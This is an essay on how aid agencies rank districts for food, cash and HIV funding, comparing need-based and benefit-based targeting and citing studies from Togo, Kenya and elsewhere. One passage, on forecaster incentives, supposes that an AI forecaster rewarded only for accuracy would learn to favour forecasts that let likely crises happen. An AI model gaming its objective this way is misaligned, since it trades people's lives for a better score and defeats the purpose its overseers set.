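Suppose an agency has one convoy of food and two districts that need it. In District A, the chance of Emergency (Phase 4) is 80 percent without the food and 75 percent with it, because fighters have blocked most of the roads. In District B, where the roads are open, the food would cut the chance from 40 percent to 15 percent. A system that ranks districts by their chance of Emergency would send the convoy to A, but one that ranks them by how much the food reduces that chance would send it to B. Over 100 such choices, always picking B would avert about 25 emergencies, compared with about 5 for always picking A.

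A system could also rank districts by severity, or how badly off people would be, rather than by how likely each district is to cross a threshold. If an Emergency in either district would kill 200 people, the convoy prevents 10 deaths on average in A and 50 in B. But if an Emergency in A would kill 1,200 people, perhaps because many are already weak, the convoy prevents 60 deaths there on average, and A becomes the better choice. Severity is therefore only part of what determines the benefit of aid.

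Hunger maps mostly show how severe hunger is. FEWS NET adds an exclamation mark where current food aid is probably keeping an area out of a worse phase, but the mark doesn't show where more aid would help most.

### The case for the worst off

Officially, the UN starts with need. OCHA, its humanitarian office, bases its 2026 plans on impartiality and reaching "those in most urgent distress first". When funding collapsed in 2025, UN relief chief Tom Fletcher called the result "a triage of human survival", according to Global Issues' *Brutal cuts mean brutal choices warns UN relief chief, launching ‘survival appeal’* (2025). His reduced appeal was meant to reach the most urgent needs and send money where it could do the most good. Those aims conflict whenever the neediest place is also the hardest to help.

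In practice, the UN has put the most severe needs first. OCHA's *Inter-Agency Coordinated Appeals* (2025) started with the two worst levels of a five-level UN severity scale, which covers food and other needs. The UN's appeal for 2027 asks for $37 billion to help 148 million people, and a larger share of the effort is going to those with the most severe needs (allAfrica, 2026).

The moral argument is that people in greater danger have a stronger claim to help, and that families in A shouldn't lose their place because they live near a war. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) accepts that there can be strong ethical reasons to put people at high risk first, and that doing so often matches the public's idea of who deserves help.

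Ranking districts by risk also has a practical advantage, because an agency only has to estimate what would happen without aid. To rank them by benefit, it must estimate what would happen with aid as well, and no past record shows both outcomes for the same district at the same time.

### The case for averting the most deaths

For every 100 times an agency chooses A over B, 20 more emergencies occur. The agency could justify this only if it valued averting one emergency in A more than averting five in B.

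It's hard to see why concern for the worst off should favor A just because its risk is higher. The people who end up worst off are those who starve, wherever they live, and a child who starves in B is no better off than one who starves in A, even though B looked safer beforehand. So unless an Emergency in A would be much worse than one in B, concern for the worst off is also a reason to choose B.

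*Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (Sharma and Wilder, 2024) used five randomised trials to compare the two ways of ranking people. The trials tested grants to very poor Indian families, American job training, small school classes in Tennessee, acupuncture for headaches, and liquorice for sore throats after surgery. In most of them, people at higher risk seemed to gain more on average, but the estimates were very uncertain. In the job training trial, people at higher risk gained no more than anyone else.

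When a model predicted each person's benefit from information available beforehand, ranking by benefit clearly beat ranking by risk only for the school classes. The researchers then imitated a much better predictor by letting the model use people's actual outcomes, and ranking by benefit did better in all five trials. It usually still did better when they gave extra weight to people at high risk. Where ranking by benefit worked at all, they typically had to weight people at the 75th percentile of risk at least 4.5 times as heavily as people at the 25th before ranking by risk did better.

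The second test probably exaggerates the advantage, because the model was fitted to the same outcomes used to test it, so the measured advantage includes luck as well as real differences in benefit. Also, none of the trials were about famine.

Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, a study of a charity's cash payments in Kenya. They found that choosing only the most deprived households was unattractive unless the planner had an extreme preference for redistribution. In their 2022 working paper, they warned that a planner using simpler prediction models could reach a different conclusion.

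Benefit is the better target when an agency can estimate it, but there is too little evidence on what hunger aid achieves to rank places precisely by benefit. Agencies should probably start with severity and depart from it when they know of a large difference in benefit, such as when a blocked road will stop most of the trucks from reaching A. They can identify differences that large without machine learning.

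### Does this reward people who block aid?

Ranking places by how much aid would help them can reward armies for blocking it. If an army that wants a district to go hungry closes the road, sending food there does less good, so agencies that follow the ranking will send the food elsewhere, and other armies may learn that the tactic works. The danger is real because starvation is among the weapons in today's wars, according to the head of the aid organisation Concern Worldwide.

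But ranking areas by need doesn't get food to A when the road is blocked. If the convoy goes to A anyway, most of its food may sit at a checkpoint while people in B go hungry. Fighters may also steal the food, as they did in Somalia before the 2011 famine, and that rewards them more directly.

An agency can also consider more than one kind of help. Suppose that with open roads the convoy would cut A's chance of Emergency from 80 percent to 30 percent. Opening the road would then add 45 percentage points to the convoy's current 5-point reduction. Even if negotiators had only a one-in-three chance of success, negotiation would add 15 points on average. A ranking by benefit that included negotiation could put A first for diplomats' time and B first for food.

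Agencies could go further and promise to hold a share of food for blocked districts, so that closing a road never frees supplies for somewhere else. This would leave some people in B hungry now in the hope of fewer blockades later. It is worthwhile only if commanders pay attention to how agencies divide food, and many probably besiege towns for military reasons that such a promise wouldn't change. The objection is a good reason to keep A prominent on the public map of need and to keep pressing for access, but not to send food that can't arrive.

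### What a forecaster gains from accuracy

Suppose donors pay forecasters for accuracy, measured by squared error. If the chance of Emergency is p and the forecaster publishes p, the expected squared error is p(1 − p), which is smallest when the outcome is nearly certain.

In another example, aid would cut the chance of Emergency from 95 percent to 50 percent in District C, and from 10 percent to 5 percent in District D. There is only enough aid for one district, and the forecaster knows which one will get it.

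| Where the aid goes | Emergencies in 100 such pairs of districts | Expected squared error, both districts together |
|---|---|---|
| C | 60 | 0.34 |
| D | 100 | 0.10 |

The forecaster scores far better if the aid goes to D, where it does the least good, and C's crisis arrives as predicted. Accuracy and welfare don't always conflict. Sending the convoy to B rather than A gives both fewer emergencies and a smaller error. But a payment for accuracy rewards the smaller error in both situations, whether or not the aid went where it helps most.

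Few analysts would want a district to starve to improve their accuracy score, but the incentive could still affect smaller decisions, such as how urgently they word a warning or whether they wait another month to issue it. Software has no moral concerns to limit the incentive's effect. If developers train a system to account for the effects of its own forecasts and reward it only for accuracy, training will favour forecasts that make outcomes more predictable, including forecasts that let a likely crisis happen. Even ordinary retraining can settle on accurate forecasts that leave too many people in crisis, as in the earlier example of proportional aid.

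Paying forecasters only for good outcomes doesn't work either, because a forecaster could warn of Emergency everywhere and collect the reward whenever the rains were good. Donors would soon stop believing the warnings.

### The cost of waiting for a better forecast

Donors who value accuracy may also wait too long. In *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* (2025), Shirali, Procaccia and Abebe show that forecasts for individuals can improve while the choice of whom to help gets worse. In their model, each person has a fixed chance of "failing" in each period, for example by dropping out of school or losing a home. A planner sees more warning signs as time passes, but the people at highest risk tend to fail first. Those who remain are more alike and so harder to rank.

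The same could happen with districts. Suppose 20 of 100 districts each have a 50 percent chance of reaching Emergency every month, and the other 80 each have a 5 percent chance. There is enough food for 20 districts. A poor forecast made today identifies 12 of the 20 most endangered. After two months, about 15 of those 20 have already reached Emergency, so even with a perfect forecast, food could protect only the remaining five.

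Shirali and colleagues found that large budgets and large differences in risk favour acting early. They saw the same pattern in simulations based on American school-dropout records.

Their mathematical limit on waiting is less useful for a hunger season. They conclude that waiting beyond the halfway point is rarely worthwhile, but their formula adds several periods to that point. For a 12-month season with enough money to help a tenth of the people and warning signs about twice as common as failures, the limit is nearly 19 months, even with the greatest inequality the formula allows. It therefore doesn't rule out waiting all year.

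The model also treats anyone who has failed as beyond help. That's true of someone who has died, but a district in Emergency can still receive food. The study therefore supports acting early mainly when delay causes deaths, and it can't be used to determine how early to act in any particular famine.

### Learning what aid does before choosing a goal

Kim and Perdomo address the conflict between accuracy and welfare by separating two jobs. Researchers learn how outcomes respond to each possible decision. The people in charge then choose an objective, and a short calculation finds the decision that serves it best.

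For Districts A and B, researchers would need to estimate the chance of Emergency in each district with and without the convoy. Suppose planners decide to send a convoy only if it lowers that chance by at least 10 percentage points. B gets one and A doesn't. If the planners later decide that people in A should count three times as much, A's 5-point reduction counts as 15 and A qualifies too, without anyone retraining the model. The method decides each case separately, so planners have to account for a fixed budget through a threshold like this 10-point minimum, which they could raise until they had enough convoys for every district that qualified.

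Kim and Perdomo call a model that can serve a whole set of objectives in this way a *performative omnipredictor*. They prove that one exists, and that an algorithm can learn it from data in which someone assigned the decisions at random. The algorithm works by repeated checks:

1. Take one of the objectives and a rule for making decisions, such as "send cash only where markets work".
2. Compare the average result the model predicts under that rule with the result the random data imply.
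3. If the two differ by more than a small margin, ε, correct the model and check again.

The checks also cover the rules the model would recommend. Once the model passes every check, its recommendation for each objective is at most 2ε worse than the best comparison rule. The number of corrections grows at most in proportion to 1/ε², so halving ε could take four times as many corrections.

One of their abstract examples, adapted here to aid, shows why an ordinary model may not be enough. Suppose cash cuts the chance of crisis from 70 to 30 percent where markets work, but drives up prices and raises the chance from 30 to 70 percent where they don't. If both kinds of district are equally common, a simple model that adds the effect of cash to the effect of markets will estimate that neither has any effect and predict 50 percent everywhere. The check exposes this mistake because the model predicts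 a crisis rate of 50 percent under the rule of sending cash only where markets work, while the rate in the data is 30 percent.

The method requires random assignment, which is a serious obstacle because it means drawing lots for aid. An agency can choose its goal later, but only from objectives that the developers included and outcomes that somebody recorded, so a model trained on IPC phases can't later be used to minimise deaths. Developers can prepare the model for a change in the mix of districts, but not for districts that start responding differently to the same aid. The method also serves bad objectives as readily as good ones, so an army could decide which road to close using the same four numbers that help an agency place a convoy.

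### Could the same HIV money prevent more infections?

In *Causal Machine Learning for Cost-Effective Allocation of Development Aid*, Kuzmanovic, Frauen and colleagues (2024) tried to estimate the effects of aid without random assignment, using data from 105 countries that together received more than $5.2 billion in HIV aid in 2017. Their software compressed 14 facts about each country into a few numbers, then combined similar countries to estimate what would have happened with more or less aid. It used these estimates to draw a curve for each country showing how fast new infections would fall at different levels of funding.

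The curves differed a lot between countries. Another $50 million would increase the expected fall in the infection rate from 6.94 to 7.76 percent in Mozambique, but only from 4.15 to 4.29 percent in Congo. Redistributing the whole budget to minimise infections would prevent about 49,000 of the year's 1.49 million new cases, or 3.3 percent, plus or minus 1.8 percentage points. Zambia would receive $366 million more and Nigeria $329 million.

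These figures depend on the assumption that the researchers measured everything that affects both aid and infections. They tested the method on partly simulated data, where they knew the true effects, and its error was at least 23 percent lower than that of rival methods. They also note that its prediction for the actual allocation matched the real number of infections. This match supports the forecast but is weak evidence of what would happen if donors moved the money. Nobody had tested the new allocation in practice, and the researchers present it as an illustration, not an ideal plan.

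The calculation also counts every infection equally and gives no extra weight to countries in greater need. The researchers made this defensible choice when they specified what the software should minimise.

### Finding the poorest people in Togo

Togo's Covid-19 relief programme, Novissi, by contrast, targeted need. In 2020 the government wanted to pay the poorest people in the country's 100 poorest cantons, its smallest administrative areas, but had no register of household incomes. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, surveyed phone users and trained a model to predict poverty from phone use.

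There was money for 29 percent of people in those areas. The model missed 53 percent of the poorest 29 percent, while the other methods available to the government would have missed between 59 and 78 percent. It also couldn't help anyone without access to a phone. When the model or the phone records were about 18 months old, the share of payments that went to the right people fell by 10 to 14 percent, which nearly wiped out the gain over choosing recipients by area.

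A randomised trial later showed that the money did some good. J-PAL's *Mobile Phone Data Compared to Household Surveys* describes how researchers compared 27,673 people who received monthly payments with 21,410 who were paid later. In surveys, the first group reported slightly better food security (0.064 standard deviations), mental health (0.072) and economic status (0.04). Phone records had helped find poor people, but they didn't reliably measure these gains, so a system that learned only from phone data could not have ranked people by how much the cash helped them.

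Better data can also cost too much. *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) compared targeting methods using data from Bangladesh and Togo. Surveys that estimate poverty from a household's characteristics were the most accurate, but phone data were more cost-effective when the budget was small relative to the number of households to screen. The paper estimates that phone data would raise welfare most in up to 30 percent of countries' programmes. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) describes the same trade-off in a hypothetical programme in Ethiopia, where administrators can spend money on gathering data about more households or on paying more of them.

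### What should count as helping?

Changes in IPC phase are a crude basis for ranking places by how much aid would help, because aid can save lives without changing the phase. Four other measures better reflect what matters to people.

| Measure | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | The worst outcome, and one that no later aid can undo | The suffering of survivors; deaths are also hard to count, and the count comes too late to guide the response |
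| Child wasting (being dangerously thin) | Harm to the body, which surveyors can measure directly | Adults, children who have already died, and whether hunger or disease is to blame |
| Food eaten | The thing food aid is meant to change, often within weeks | Animals sold and debts taken on to buy the food, and differences in what people normally eat |
| Recipients' own judgement | How people weigh food against debt, fear and everything else | The dead and small children; answers may also reflect low expectations or hopes of more aid |

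Deaths should matter most in judging famine prevention, but they are a poor guide during a single season, as the uncertain death rate in Ayod County showed. Wasting and diets change soon enough to help an agency adjust its response. *AllotNet* (2026), which describes a model of moral judgement in aid allocation, uses two standard survey scores, one for what families eat and one for how they cope when food runs short.

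People's own judgement is especially useful for identifying benefits that the other measures leave out. In the Bangladeshi flood study, for example, early cash increased life satisfaction.

The measure also affects which kind of aid looks best. A system that maximises food scores will send food even where treating malaria would save more children. A toddler's death and a grandmother's count equally in a death toll, but the toddler's counts for more when the measure is years of life lost. Just over half of those who died in Somalia's 2010–12 emergency were children under five, so choosing between these two measures could change where a lot of money goes.

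Developers often settle this question unintentionally when they choose a label from whatever data they have. In Togo, the government at least stated its goal of reaching the poorest regions and then the poorest phone users within them. Donors can also set goals because they can withhold funding, but they answer to voters who won't go hungry if the choice is wrong.

The people who may need the aid have the best claim to decide what counts as helping. They know whether a family would give up some food to keep its last goat. According to *AllotNet*'s summary of earlier research, letting communities choose recipients makes the choice somewhat less accurate but more legitimate. But a village can't fairly compare its need with that of a district it has never seen, and each district would have reason to favour itself. Representatives of many districts could agree on the weights before the season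 starts, when nobody yet knows which of them will have the blocked road.
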